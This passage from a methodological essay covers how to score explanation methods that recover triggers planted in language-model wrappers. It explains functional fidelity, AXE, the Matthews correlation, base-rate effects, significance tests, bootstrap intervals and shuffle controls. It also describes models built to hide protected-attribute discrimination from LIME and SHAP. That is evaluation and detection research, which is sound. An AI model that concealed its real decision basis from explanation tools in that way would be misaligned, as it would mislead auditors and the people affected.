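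Conjunctive triggers produce a simpler conflict between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. A topic with commonality 1 and positivity 5 gets a long answer under the planted trigger. Suppose removing a feature means replacing commonality with 5 or positivity with 1. An explanation that names only commonality gets the best possible score for comprehensiveness, because removing commonality makes the answer short, but the worst possible score for sufficiency, because keeping commonality and removing positivity also makes the answer short. An explanation that names both features gets the best possible score on both tests. Comprehensiveness alone therefore can't show that an explanation of a conjunctive trigger is missing a condition.

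Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because explanations are ambiguous. An explanation that names commonality could mean that the long answer depends on commonality or that commonality is enough to produce one. They conclude that the evaluator should choose the test according to how people will use the explanation. This is convincing for lists of important features, but an extracted rule is less ambiguous because it states the condition under which the output should change.

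### Predicting outputs from the named features

Removing features can also create unrealistic inputs, and someone can design a model to exploit this. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) propose *AXE* in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. The method avoids artificial inputs and needs no answer key. It applies to attributions for individual predictions on tabular data. For each input, AXE takes the explanation's most important features and finds the real inputs with the most similar values for them. It then uses the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the original input. The score is the share of correct predictions.

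In the running example, suppose all 25 types are equally common and AXE uses enough neighbours to get a reliable majority. If the explanation always names only commonality, the neighbours are topics with the same commonality score. Three-fifths of the topics with a commonality score of 1 or 2 get long answers, so AXE predicts a long answer for all of them and is right on 84% of topics overall, the same as rule A. Most topics at every positivity score get short answers, so if the explanation names only positivity, AXE always predicts a short answer and is right on 76%. If the explanation names both features, AXE is right on 100%.

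Rawal and colleagues tested AXE on models built to hide discrimination. Each model based its decisions on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP creates, so those methods would attribute its decisions to a harmless feature. In all ten tests on credit and criminal justice data, AXE scored explanations that named the protected attribute higher than those that named a harmless feature. A metric that perturbs the most important feature failed three times, and one that perturbs the least important feature failed seven times.

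These are strong results, but the researchers knew which explanations were right only because the attack had planted a rule in the models. They needed that rule to check that AXE works, although AXE can be calculated without one.

AXE can also reward a feature that predicts the output without affecting it. If, as before, "negativity at most 3" and "positivity at least 3" agree for 95% of uncommon topics, an explanation that named commonality and negativity could score at least 98%, even though the wrapper never reads the negativity rating.

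Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection to answer keys in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*. They consider models that make similar predictions in different ways. For example, one model gives two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.3. Measures that compare only the order or sign of the features give an explanation the same score for both models, even though the features' relative importance differs.

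That criticism applies to scores for feature rankings. Functional fidelity can distinguish rules that set different conditions on the same features, but not rules that fire on the same test inputs, so the choice of inputs matters.

### Observed, possible and held-out inputs

Sovrano measures functional fidelity on the topics in his collection. This gives common types of topic more weight, which is appropriate if the collection resembles the topics the rules will be used on. But eleven ratings from 1 to 5 have about 49 million possible combinations, and even his largest collection, with 10,544 topics, contains at most 0.02% of them. The score may not show what a rule would do on the rest.

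Giving every possible combination equal weight can reverse the result. The table compares C with "commonality at most 2 and negativity at most 3". The observed collection has 1,000 topics spread evenly over commonality and positivity, and the negativity and positivity conditions agree 95% of the time, as assumed above.

| Rule | Agreement on observed topics | Agreement on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
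| C: commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 4 | 92% | 92% |
| Commonality at most 2 and negativity at most 3 | 98% | 81% |

The rule with negativity wins on the observed topics because negativity is usually low when positivity is high. It loses when all combinations count equally, because positive topics are then as likely to be negative as any others. Many of these combinations may never occur, so 81% is a poor guide to the rule's performance on real topics, but it does show that the rule uses the wrong feature.

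With a planted trigger, both calculations take little work. The trigger and the extracted rules are conditions on the ratings, so a program can evaluate them on any combination of ratings without running the language model. Measuring agreement with the model takes more work, because it requires a real topic with those ratings and the model's answer about it.

Scoring rules on the same data used to find them can also overstate how well they work, because a flexible method can fit accidents in the data, such as a few topics whose answers happened to be unusually long. Extracting rules from one part of the data and scoring them on another tests whether they work on new inputs.

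Sovrano and colleagues looked for individual units inside language models whose activity affected whether the model produced a certain outcome. They replaced a unit's activity with its average value and extracted a rule to predict which inputs would then give a different outcome. There was no planted trigger, so they compared each rule with the changes they observed. They counted only rules that fired on at least 0.5% of the eligible inputs.

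| Minimum Matthews correlation | Rules passing when learned on one part and scored on another | Rules passing when fitted and scored on all data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 399 | 1,210 |
| 0.80 | 151 | 1,073 |
| 0.90 | 12 | 926 |

Overfitting probably explains much of the gap, especially at 0.90, but it can't be the only cause, because in two of the six combinations of model and task, more rules passed on the held-out data (114 compared with 41, and 12 compared with 10). The procedures also learned their rules from different amounts of data, and held-out scores are calculated from fewer inputs, so chance has more influence on which rules pass.

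Functional fidelity is less prone to this kind of overfitting than agreement with the model. A rule that covers a few accidentally long answers agrees better with the outputs, but those topics are no more likely than others to meet the planted trigger. Sparse data can still make a wrong threshold score well. If a collection has hardly any uncommon topics with a positivity of exactly 3, C will score almost as well as B on both the original data and a random held-out sample. The scorer would need to collect more such topics to tell the two rules apart.

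## Turning agreement into a number with the Matthews correlation

When the trigger is rare, a rule that never fires gets a high score on simple agreement. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) instead measures how strongly the rule's firing correlates with the trigger's. It is 1 if they fire on exactly the same inputs, 0 if the trigger is equally likely whether or not the rule fires, and −1 if the rule fires on exactly the inputs where the trigger does not.

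### From four counts to a correlation

The formula uses all four counts:

MCC = (hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) / √[(hits + false alarms) × (hits + misses) × (correct rejections + false alarms) × (correct rejections + misses)]

In the running example, the trigger is "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3", and rule A is "commonality at most 2". Rule A has 6 hits, 4 false alarms, no misses and 15 correct rejections, so its MCC is (6 × 15 − 4 × 0)/√(10 × 6 × 19 × 15), or 0.69.

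*The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) traces the measure to a 1975 paper by Matthews on comparing chemical structures. In 2000, Baldi and colleagues proposed it as a standard measure for machine learning. Statisticians call the same quantity the phi coefficient.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between two columns of ones and zeros. The first column has a 1 for every input on which the trigger fires, and the second has a 1 for every input on which the rule fires. Let p be the share of ones in the trigger's column, q the share in the rule's column, and h the share of inputs on which both fire.

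1. The covariance of two columns is the mean of their product minus the product of their means. The product is 1 only for a hit, so the covariance is h − pq. The term pq is the share of hits to expect if the rule fired without regard to the trigger.
2. The standard deviation of a column of ones and zeros is √(p(1 − p)) for the trigger and √(q(1 − q)) for the rule.
3. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, or (h − pq)/√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

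For A, p is 0.24, q is 0.40 and h is 0.24. The covariance is 0.24 − 0.096 = 0.144, and dividing it by 0.209 gives 0.69 again. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by the square of the number of inputs gives the formula with counts.

Rule B, the trigger itself, has an MCC of 1. Rule C, which requires positivity of at least 4 instead of 3, scores 0.78, and rule D, which keeps only the positivity condition, scores 0.46. D agrees with the trigger less often than a rule that never fires, but its MCC is well above zero because the trigger fires on 40% of the types D selects and on none of the others. The top-k union of the list A, C, B, D scores 0.69 at the first three cutoffs and 0.32 at the fourth.

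The MCC also combines two simpler comparisons. A fires on all of the trigger's types and on 21% of the others, a difference of 0.79. The trigger fires on 60% of A's types and on none of the others, a difference of 0.60. The MCC is the square root of 0.79 × 0.60, which is 0.69. A rule therefore gets a high MCC only if both differences are large, and the second depends heavily on how common the trigger is.

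### Six coefficients for the same counts

Suppose a trigger fires on 50 of 1,000 inputs, and an extracted rule has 40 hits, 20 false alarms, 10 misses and 930 correct rejections. The rule agrees with the trigger on 97% of inputs, which is its accuracy. A rule that never fires would have an accuracy of 95%. The MCC of the extracted rule is 0.71.

Several other coefficients use the same counts. F1 combines precision, the share of the rule's firings that are hits, with recall, the share of the trigger's inputs that the rule catches. It equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). The Jaccard index divides the hits by the number of inputs on which the rule, the trigger or both fire. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rule's accuracy inside the trigger and its accuracy outside it. Cohen's kappa is the amount by which agreement exceeds chance, divided by the largest possible excess.

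| Measure | A | C | D | Rule with 40 hits in 1,000 inputs | Rule that never fires on those inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Jaccard | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0 |
| MCC | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.71 | undefined |

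F1 and the Jaccard index always rank rules in the same order, so reporting both adds little. Neither uses the correct rejections, and both change if the scorer swaps the two classes. For the rule with 40 hits, F1 is 0.73 for predicting when the trigger fires and 0.98 for predicting when it does not. The other four measures give the same score either way.

Balanced accuracy is the only measure on which A beats C, because A's four false alarms are 21% of the 19 types outside the trigger, while C's two misses are 33% of the six types inside it. Kappa and the MCC are equal when the rule and the trigger fire equally often; otherwise, kappa is closer to zero.

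### The effect of the base rate

The rule with 40 hits fires on 80% of the trigger's inputs and on 2.1% of the others. The next table keeps those two rates fixed and varies the base rate.

| Base rate | MCC | F1 | Jaccard | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
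| 1% | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.89 |

At a base rate of 1%, the rule would have about 8 hits and 21 false alarms in 1,000 inputs, so it would usually be wrong when it fired. The lower MCC reflects a real loss of usefulness, but it also means that scores for triggers with different base rates are not directly comparable. If all ratings were equally common, Sovrano's univariate condition would fire on 80% of topics and his conjunctive trigger for length on 24%. He chose the MCC because it "remains informative under class imbalance", but he does not report the base rates.

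Chicco and Jurman left kappa out of their comparison partly because it is sensitive to how often each class occurs. The table shows that the MCC is too. Only balanced accuracy stays the same when the base rate changes, so it does not reflect that about 96% of the rule's firings are false alarms at a base rate of 0.1%.

The MCC can rise even when the trigger becomes rarer. When uncommon topics fall from 40% to 10% of the collection, as in the earlier example, A's MCC rises from 0.69 to 0.76. The additional topics are all common ones, on which neither A nor the trigger fires, so A's false-alarm rate also falls. Chicco and Jurman give the MCC's limit as correct rejections grow without bound, which equals the square root of precision times recall. For A, this is √(0.6 × 1), or 0.77.

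### Rules that fire too often or too rarely

A rule can score 1 only if it fires as often as the trigger. If the trigger fires on 1% of inputs and a rule fires on 10%, the rule's MCC can be at most 0.30, even if it fires on every input where the trigger does. The lowest possible score also depends on how often each one fires. "Commonality at least 4 and positivity at most 3" never fires on the same topic as the trigger, but its MCC is −0.32 instead of −1 because the two agree on the 13 types where neither fires.

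Dividing each score by the highest MCC possible for its firing rates would remove the limit, but it would also remove information that a scorer needs here. A and D contain every topic in the trigger, and C contains only topics in the trigger, so all three already reach that maximum and would get 1.

### Rules that always or never fire

The numerator and denominator of the MCC are both zero if either the rule or the trigger fires on all of the inputs or none of them. Chicco and Jurman replace the zero counts with a tiny number and show that the MCC approaches 0 as that number shrinks, so they assign these cases an MCC of 0.

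They make an exception when only one of the four counts is above zero, assigning 1 if every input is classified correctly and −1 if none is. This is a bad convention for planted triggers. If a scorer analysed each subject area separately and the trigger never fired on any health topic, a rule that also never fired there would score 1 for health. It would be better to report that the health topics cannot test the rule.

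The convention can change an average considerably. Suppose a method scores 0.80 on 12 ground-truth pairs, and its top rule always fires on each of the other two. Its mean MCC is 0.69 if those two pairs count as 0 and 0.80 if the scorer leaves them out. Sovrano reports medians, which a few such cases affect less than means, but does not state a convention.

### Scores that depend on a few inputs

Suppose a trigger fires on 5 of 1,000 topics, and a rule catches 4 of them with one false alarm. The rule's MCC is 0.80. With the same false alarm, the MCC would be 0.91 if the rule caught all five and 0.67 if it caught three, so a single topic changes the score by more than 0.1. If the trigger fired on 250 topics and the rule caught 200 of them with 50 false alarms, missing one more would lower the MCC by only about 0.003.

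Chicco and Jurman acknowledge that the MCC can fluctuate widely when the classes are very unequal in size. A score for a rare trigger therefore needs a confidence interval, and ideally the scorer should also collect more inputs on which the trigger fires. However, adding those inputs changes the base rate, so the new score applies to a different set of inputs.

### How a collection can hide a missing condition

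A omits the condition on positivity. Only topics with a positivity of 1 or 2, which are uncommon, reveal the omission, so A's score depends on how many of them the collection contains. The table varies the mix of topics while keeping positivity scores of 3, 4 and 5 equally common.

| Share of topics that are uncommon | Share of those with positivity of at least 3 | Base rate | MCC of A | MCC of C |
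|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% (the even spread) | 24% | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 40% | 90% | 36% | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 20% | 8% | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 60% | 6% | 0.76 | 0.81 |

With the same two rules but 90% of uncommon topics positive, A scores 0.92 and beats C, even though C has both features and A has only one.

In Sovrano's study, the top RuleSHAP rule had a median MCC of 0.76 across the language models. The union of the top three rules had a median of 0.80, and the union of the top ten had 0.83. These are high correlations, but A would also score 0.76 on the collection in the last row of the table, so a median of 0.76 is compatible with rules that leave out a whole condition.

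A simple check is to set aside one of the trigger's conditions and score the rule again on only the inputs that meet the others. Among uncommon topics, A always fires, so its MCC is undefined, which makes the missing condition obvious. In the collection where 90% of those topics are positive, C's MCC among them is 0.41 and B's is still 1.

### The dispute over imbalanced data

The case for the MCC rests largely on examples where a classifier scores well on other measures but poorly on the MCC. In one from Chicco and Jurman, 91 of 100 patients are sick. A classifier identifies 90 of the sick patients but also labels all nine healthy ones as sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, but its MCC is −0.03, because a doctor would learn almost nothing from the label "sick".

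They also trained several classifiers to recognise colon cancer from gene activity. A nearest-neighbour method had the highest F1, at 0.87, but correctly identified only 52% of the healthy people on average. Gradient boosting had a lower F1, at 0.81, but identified 69% of the healthy people and had a higher MCC, at 0.55 compared with 0.48. Chicco and Jurman recommend the MCC over both F1 and accuracy. *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (2023) extends their recommendation to ROC AUC, a popular measure of how well a model's scores separate two classes across all possible thresholds.

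*On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the MCC "deteriorates seriously" on imbalanced data and is unsuitable for it. Much of this disagreement seems to come from two meanings of "robust". The MCC is robust in that a rule cannot get a high score by ignoring the rarer class, but the score still changes with the base rate, as the fall from 0.79 to 0.17 in the earlier table shows.

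Professional guidance can blur the two meanings. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, calls the MCC robust to class imbalance. It warns that precision, accuracy and F1 depend on prevalence (the medical term for the base rate) because their formulas include both positive and negative cases. The MCC's formula also includes both, so the same warning applies to it.

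Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, also considers answer keys that contain mistakes. He simulates a classifier that is right about 80% of positive cases and 80% of negative ones. At one point he groups the MCC with measures that do not depend on prevalence when the key is perfect, but by his own equations this classifier's MCC is 0.60 when half the cases are positive and 0.41 when a tenth are.

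He then supposes that the key mislabels 10% of the cases. The MCCs below come from his counts for 1,000 cases, of which 100 are truly positive.

| Answer key | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 80 | 180 | 20 | 720 | 0.41 |
| Errors unrelated to the classifier's | 90 | 170 | 90 | 650 | 0.26 |
| Errors shared with the classifier | 170 | 90 | 10 | 730 | 0.73 |

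Shared errors raise the score because mistakes common to the classifier and the key count as agreement. In Foody's most extreme case, a classifier no better than a coin toss got an MCC of up to 0.65 against a key with 30% shared errors.

A planted trigger largely avoids this problem. The wrapper and the scorer apply the same condition to the same stored ratings, so the record of when the trigger fires contains no labelling errors. The problem returns when the scorer compares rules with the model's behaviour. If the model writes long answers for 90% of the trigger's topics and 5% of the others, even the exact rule B has an MCC of only 0.83 with the answers. Shared errors could arise if the same language model told the scorer which topics were really uncommon and produced the features given to the explanation method.

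More recent work has not settled the dispute. *SoftMCC* (2026), a paper on choosing between models when classes are unequal, cites a 2019 analysis that favoured the MCC when both errors and successes matter, as well as surveys that link the choice of measure to prevalence and to how people will use the model. For planted triggers, the scorer can publish the four counts with every MCC so readers can see the base rate and calculate any other coefficient.

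### When some errors cost more than others

The MCC doesn't account for how serious different errors are. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make this objection to all the measures they review that count correct and incorrect classifications. They also find the MCC hard to interpret intuitively.

Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Doctors often choose advanced surgery if the probability is at least 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each advanced operation on a malignant tumour. The model's estimates were too low for the patients in the study. When the researchers corrected them, the model detected more cancers but produced more false alarms, and nearly all the single-number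 classification scores became much worse.

Part of Van Calster and colleagues' argument concerns models that output probabilities, and an extracted rule doesn't output them. But their point about weighing harms and benefits applies when someone uses a rule to decide which answers to correct. They recommend net benefit, which is the share of hits minus a weighted share of false alarms. The weight is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of a hit.

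With the even spread of topics, A's net benefit is 0.24 − 0.16w, where w is the weight, and C's is 0.16 because it has no false alarms. Despite its lower MCC, A is therefore the better choice if an unnecessary correction does less than half as much harm as a necessary one does good. That harm may not be negligible, since Sovrano found that an instruction meant to change one property of an answer could also change others, such as its length.

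### Comparing sets of features

A scorer can also use the MCC to compare the features a method selects with the features in the trigger. The four counts are then numbers of features instead of inputs. A hit is a selected feature that belongs to the trigger, and a correct rejection is a feature outside the trigger that the method left out.

Biologists use the same approach for other kinds of sets. *Sctensor detects many-to-many cell–cell interactions from single cell RNA-sequencing data* compares the interactions a method detects with the true ones. The paper favours the MCC over F1 because real interactions are assumed to be rarer than absent ones. It also reports false positive and false negative rates, to show whether a score comes from detecting many interactions or from selecting the right ones.

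With Sovrano's eleven features and a trigger that uses commonality and positivity, the scores would be as follows.

| Features selected | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| commonality, positivity | 2 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| commonality, positivity, interdisciplinarity | 2 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0.77 |
| commonality | 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0.67 |
| commonality, negativity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 0.39 |
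| all eleven | 2 | 9 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

Counting features ignores thresholds and directions. "Commonality at least 4 and positivity at most 3" gets a perfect score for its features but −0.32 for the inputs it selects. A paper that reports an MCC should therefore state whether it counted features or inputs.

One advantage of the feature version over the reciprocal rank of a feature ranking is that a random selection scores 0 on average whether one, two or three features are relevant. But the scorer has to decide how many features count as selected, because SHAP usually gives most of them at least a little credit. If the scorer always takes the top two, the only possible scores are −0.22, 0.39 and 1, which give the same information as relevance rank accuracy on a different scale.

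The score also depends on the number of irrelevant features. If the researcher added 90 more and the method still chose commonality and negativity, its score would rise from 0.39 to 0.49.

### Another measure called MCC

In research on recovering latent variables, MCC usually stands for mean correlation coefficient, which is a different measure. Latent variables are hidden quantities that generate the data, such as the position of an object in an image. Researchers simulate data from known latent variables, train a model to estimate them, and check how well the estimates match.

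*CausalVerse* (2025), a benchmark for such models, computes the correlation between every true variable and every estimated one. It then pairs each true variable with a different estimate so that the sum of the absolute correlations is as large as possible. The score is the average absolute correlation across these pairs.

Suppose the first true variable has correlations of 0.9 and 0.2 with two estimates, and the second has −0.3 and −0.8. The best pairing uses 0.9 and −0.8, and the score is the average of their absolute values, 0.85. The sign is ignored because a reversed estimate contains the same information. The score can't be negative, and with a limited sample even unrelated estimates usually score above 0. *CausalVerse* also has a version that keeps only the best-matching estimates, for models that return more variables than there really are. The extra estimates give such a model more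 chances of a good match by luck.

*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) and *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) both use the abbreviation in this sense. The second paper shows that the score also depends on the data. In one of its examples, a model recovers one of three variables perfectly but mixes the other two together. If each of those two estimates contains half as much of the wrong variable as of the right one, the paper's formula gives a score of 0.93 when the two variables are uncorrelated. The same mistake scores 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9.

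## Testing whether one method beats another

Sovrano ran RuleSHAP and RuleFit on the same 14 ground-truth pairs in each of five language models. With 14 pairs, ranking one more trigger first raises a method's MRR@1 by 0.07. The table converts Sovrano's MRR@1 scores into the number of pairs for which each method ranked the trigger first.

| Language model | RuleFit | RuleSHAP | Difference | Ratio |
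|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5 | 9 | 4 | 1.80 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 8 | 5 | 2.67 |
| Total | 22 | 40 | 18 | 1.82 |

RuleSHAP is ahead on every model, but the 70 pairs are not independent. They come from three templates, and the non-convex template repeats the conditions of the conjunctive one, so there are only four distinct conditions. A method that finds "commonality at most 4" in one model's answers has a good chance of finding it for length, information overload and oversimplification, and one discovery would then count as three successes.

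### Two headlines from one table

In the first version of the paper, Sovrano claims that RuleSHAP improved on RuleFit's MRR@1 by 94%. In the third version, the claimed improvement is 82%, although the scores in the two versions agree up to rounding. Sovrano does not explain the change, but averaging the scores in a different way would account for it.

Dividing the totals gives 40/22, a gain of 82%. Averaging the five models' ratios instead gives a gain of 92% from the counts, or 94.7% from the two-decimal scores in the first version. Those scores seem to be truncated rather than rounded (5/14 is 0.357 but appears as 0.35), and truncating 94.7% in the same way gives 94%.

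The average of the ratios depends heavily on the models where RuleFit did worst. If RuleFit had ranked two triggers first for Llama 3.1 70B instead of three, the average gain would have risen from 92% to 119%, but the gain in the totals only from 82% to 90%. If RuleFit had ranked none first, the average would have been undefined.

Researchers should report the counts, 40 of 70 compared with 22 of 70, because they do not depend on a choice of average. Readers can also see from the counts, but not from either percentage, that RuleSHAP failed to put the trigger first in 30 cases.

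Sarkar found that a similar choice changed one of his own headline figures. He had measured some combinations of prompt and language model more than once and needed a rule for which measurements to keep. When he preferred the runs with the larger budget, 35 of 127 combinations (28%) gave identical results every time. When he preferred the earliest runs, only 26 (20%) did. He considers both rules defensible, but he had not recorded which one he used.

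### What the Wilcoxon test assumes

Sovrano compared the two methods' reciprocal ranks with one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests. The p-values were 0.003 for RR@1, 0.0008 for RR@3 and 0.0009 for RR@10, with effect sizes of 0.37 to 0.42.

The test starts with the difference between the two methods' reciprocal ranks on each pair. Suppose one method ranks four triggers 1st, 2nd, 1st and 4th, and another ranks them 2nd, not at all, 3rd and 3rd. The differences are 0.50, 0.50, 0.67 and −0.08. The test orders them by size, ignoring the sign, and gives the smallest a rank of 1, the two tied differences 2.5 each and the largest 4. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 9 out of a possible 10. If each difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, a total of at least 9 would occur in 2 of the 16 combinations of signs, so the one-sided p-value is 0.125.

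This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, which is doubtful when several pairs share a condition. It also requires deciding how to treat pairs on which the methods tie. Sovrano's main text gives neither the number of pairs in the test nor the treatment of ties. Sarkar reported his main comparison under two treatments of ties, and the results differed little (p = 0.0046 and 0.0036).

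At a cutoff of 1, every difference is 1, 0 or −1, so the test compares only the number of gains with the number of losses. The table above gives the net gain of 18 but not these two numbers. If RuleSHAP had gained 18 triggers and lost none, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.000004. If it had gained 29 and lost 11, the p-value would be 0.003, the same as Sovrano's. Readers can repeat the test if a paper reports both gains and losses.

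Treating each language model as one observation gives a more conservative test. RuleSHAP wins on all five models, which would happen by chance once in 32 times, so the one-sided p-value is 0.031, the smallest that five models can produce. If each template is one observation instead, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, because there are only three templates, so the result cannot be significant at the usual 5% level.

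Sovrano also tested RuleSHAP without the step that uses SHAP's attributions in the lasso. That version ranked 33 triggers first, compared with 40 for the full method. The full method did better on four models and tied on one, so the same approach gives a one-sided p-value of 0.063. The step may well help, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that RuleSHAP beats RuleFit.

Sovrano applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction to his three tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first that fails. All three pass. The correction accounts for the number of tests but not for the dependence between pairs. The three results also don't confirm one another, because they use the same lists of rules and differ only in how far down each list they go.

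### Resampling whole models or templates

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by drawing new samples, with replacement, from the data. To respect the grouping, the scorer draws whole groups:

1. Draw five language models at random from the five, so that some may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all 14 pairs for each model drawn, with both methods' scores.
3. Calculate the difference in MRR@1.
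4. Repeat this several thousand times and report the range of the middle 95% of the differences.

For RuleSHAP and RuleFit, the observed difference is 0.26 and the interval runs from 0.16 to 0.33. This supports the claim that RuleSHAP is better than RuleFit on models like these five, with the same templates.

Resampling the templates instead tests whether the result would hold for other triggers. Sovrano's averages imply that RuleSHAP's lead was 4 of 15 pairs for the univariate template, 10 of 25 for the conjunctive one and 4 of 30 for the non-convex one, or 0.27, 0.40 and 0.13 per pair. Three templates allow only 27 equally likely draws, and each template makes up the whole of one draw, or 3.7% of the total. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end, so it runs from 0.13 to 0.40, the same range as the three values themselves. Sovrano also designed the templates to be increasingly difficult,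 so they are not a random sample of possible triggers.

Even a grouped bootstrap can understate uncertainty when there are few groups. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tested intervals on simulated data with several texts from each person. With 20 people, 95% intervals made by resampling whole people contained the true value 91.7% of the time. A hierarchical bootstrap, which also resamples each person's texts, reached 94.7%.

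In one set of simulations with strongly correlated data in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), intervals for F1 that ignored the groups contained the true value only 13% to 15% of the time. Intervals that allowed for the groups contained it 47% of the time in the smallest samples and 70% in samples four times as large. The interval of 0.16 to 0.33, which is based on five models, is therefore probably too narrow.

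The usual measure of this loss is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the average size of a group and the ICC is the correlation between results in the same group. If the 14 results for each model had a correlation of 0.1, the design effect would be 2.3 and the 70 pairs would be worth about 30 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be worth about 14.

Large tests can also have too few questions to tell models apart. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined the top ten language models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The analysis accounted for the grouping of questions by subject and resampled the subjects. In almost every resample, there were too few questions to separate five or six of the nine pairs of models next to each other in the ranking.

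When a study ranks several methods, the bootstrap can also show which places in the ranking are stable. Sarkar resampled the prompts repeatedly and ranked his eight language models on each sample. The last model stayed last in 99% of the samples, but the top two kept their places in only 68%, and the middle four in 27% to 48%. All the models should be scored on the same prompts because different prompts can create a false difference. Two of his models averaged 0.96 and 0.70, but both scored 1 on the only two prompts they had both completed.

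### Intervals for the Matthews correlation

An MCC also needs a confidence interval, because its four counts come from a sample of topics. *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (Itaya, Tamura and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods. The simpler one estimates the standard error from the four counts and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors either side of the MCC. The other converts the MCC to Fisher's z, which is ½ × ln[(1 + MCC)/(1 − MCC)], calculates the interval on that scale and converts the ends back. This allows for the lopsided variation of correlations near 1.

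The table applies both to two rules from the previous section, each scored on 1,000 inputs.

| Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | MCC | Simple interval | Interval from Fisher's z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 10 | 930 | 0.71 | 0.62 to 0.81 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 994 | 0.80 | 0.53 to 1.07 | 0.33 to 0.95 |

For the rarer trigger, the simple interval includes impossible values above 1. The interval from Fisher's z avoids this, but it is so wide that we can learn little about the rule from the score. Both intervals rely on the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. The second rule has 1,000 inputs, but its MCC depends almost entirely on six of them. *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*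 (2025) extends the Fisher's z method to outputs in more than two categories, such as short, medium and long answers.

Comparing two rules requires an interval for the difference between their MCCs. The rules are scored on the same topics, so the scorer has to record whether each rule fires on each topic and whether the trigger does. In the running example, rule C scored 0.78 and rule A scored 0.69. By the simple method, the interval for the 0.09 difference is −0.03 to 0.20 with 250 topics and 0.03 to 0.15 with 1,000.

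These intervals treat the extracted rules as fixed. An explanation method might extract different rules from a different set of topics, and the intervals would include that variation only if the method were rerun on each resampled set.

Sovrano summarises functional fidelity with medians across models, which can hide complete failures. RuleSHAP's top rule had a median MCC of 0.76. If the five values behind it were 0.80, 0.79, 0.76, 0 and 0, the median would still be 0.76. A scorer can avoid this by publishing the MCC for every pair in every model, or at least the number of pairs that score below a stated minimum.

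### Controls that should produce low scores

Randomly ranking each method's own rules is the easiest control to run, but it tests only how well the method ranks its rules, not whether it can find the right one.

Shuffling the outputs tests the whole procedure. The scorer gives each topic the measurements of another topic's answer and reruns the explanation method from the beginning, including any SHAP calculations. The ratings and the answer key stay the same, but shuffling breaks their link to the answers. If none of 199 shuffled runs scores as high as the real one, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. The test requires no new answers from the language model.

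A method should sometimes recover a trigger from shuffled data by chance. Eleven features with four possible thresholds and two directions give 88 single-condition rules, two of which are equivalent to the univariate trigger, so a method that picked one at random would be right 2.3% of the time. Rules with one condition on each of two features number 3,520, and only one matches the conjunctive trigger for length. Recovering that trigger repeatedly from shuffled outputs would suggest that information about the key had leaked into the method.

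The third control is the language model without any planted instruction. MRR cannot be calculated for this control, because a trigger that does not exist has no correct rank. Suppose two methods rank the trigger for length first in all five models that contain it, but the second method also ranks it first in four of the five unmodified models. Both have an MRR of 1, even though the second usually reports the trigger whether or not it is present. The scorer should therefore also count how often each method confidently reports an absent trigger, and should define "confidently" in advance, for instance as ranking the trigger in the top three.

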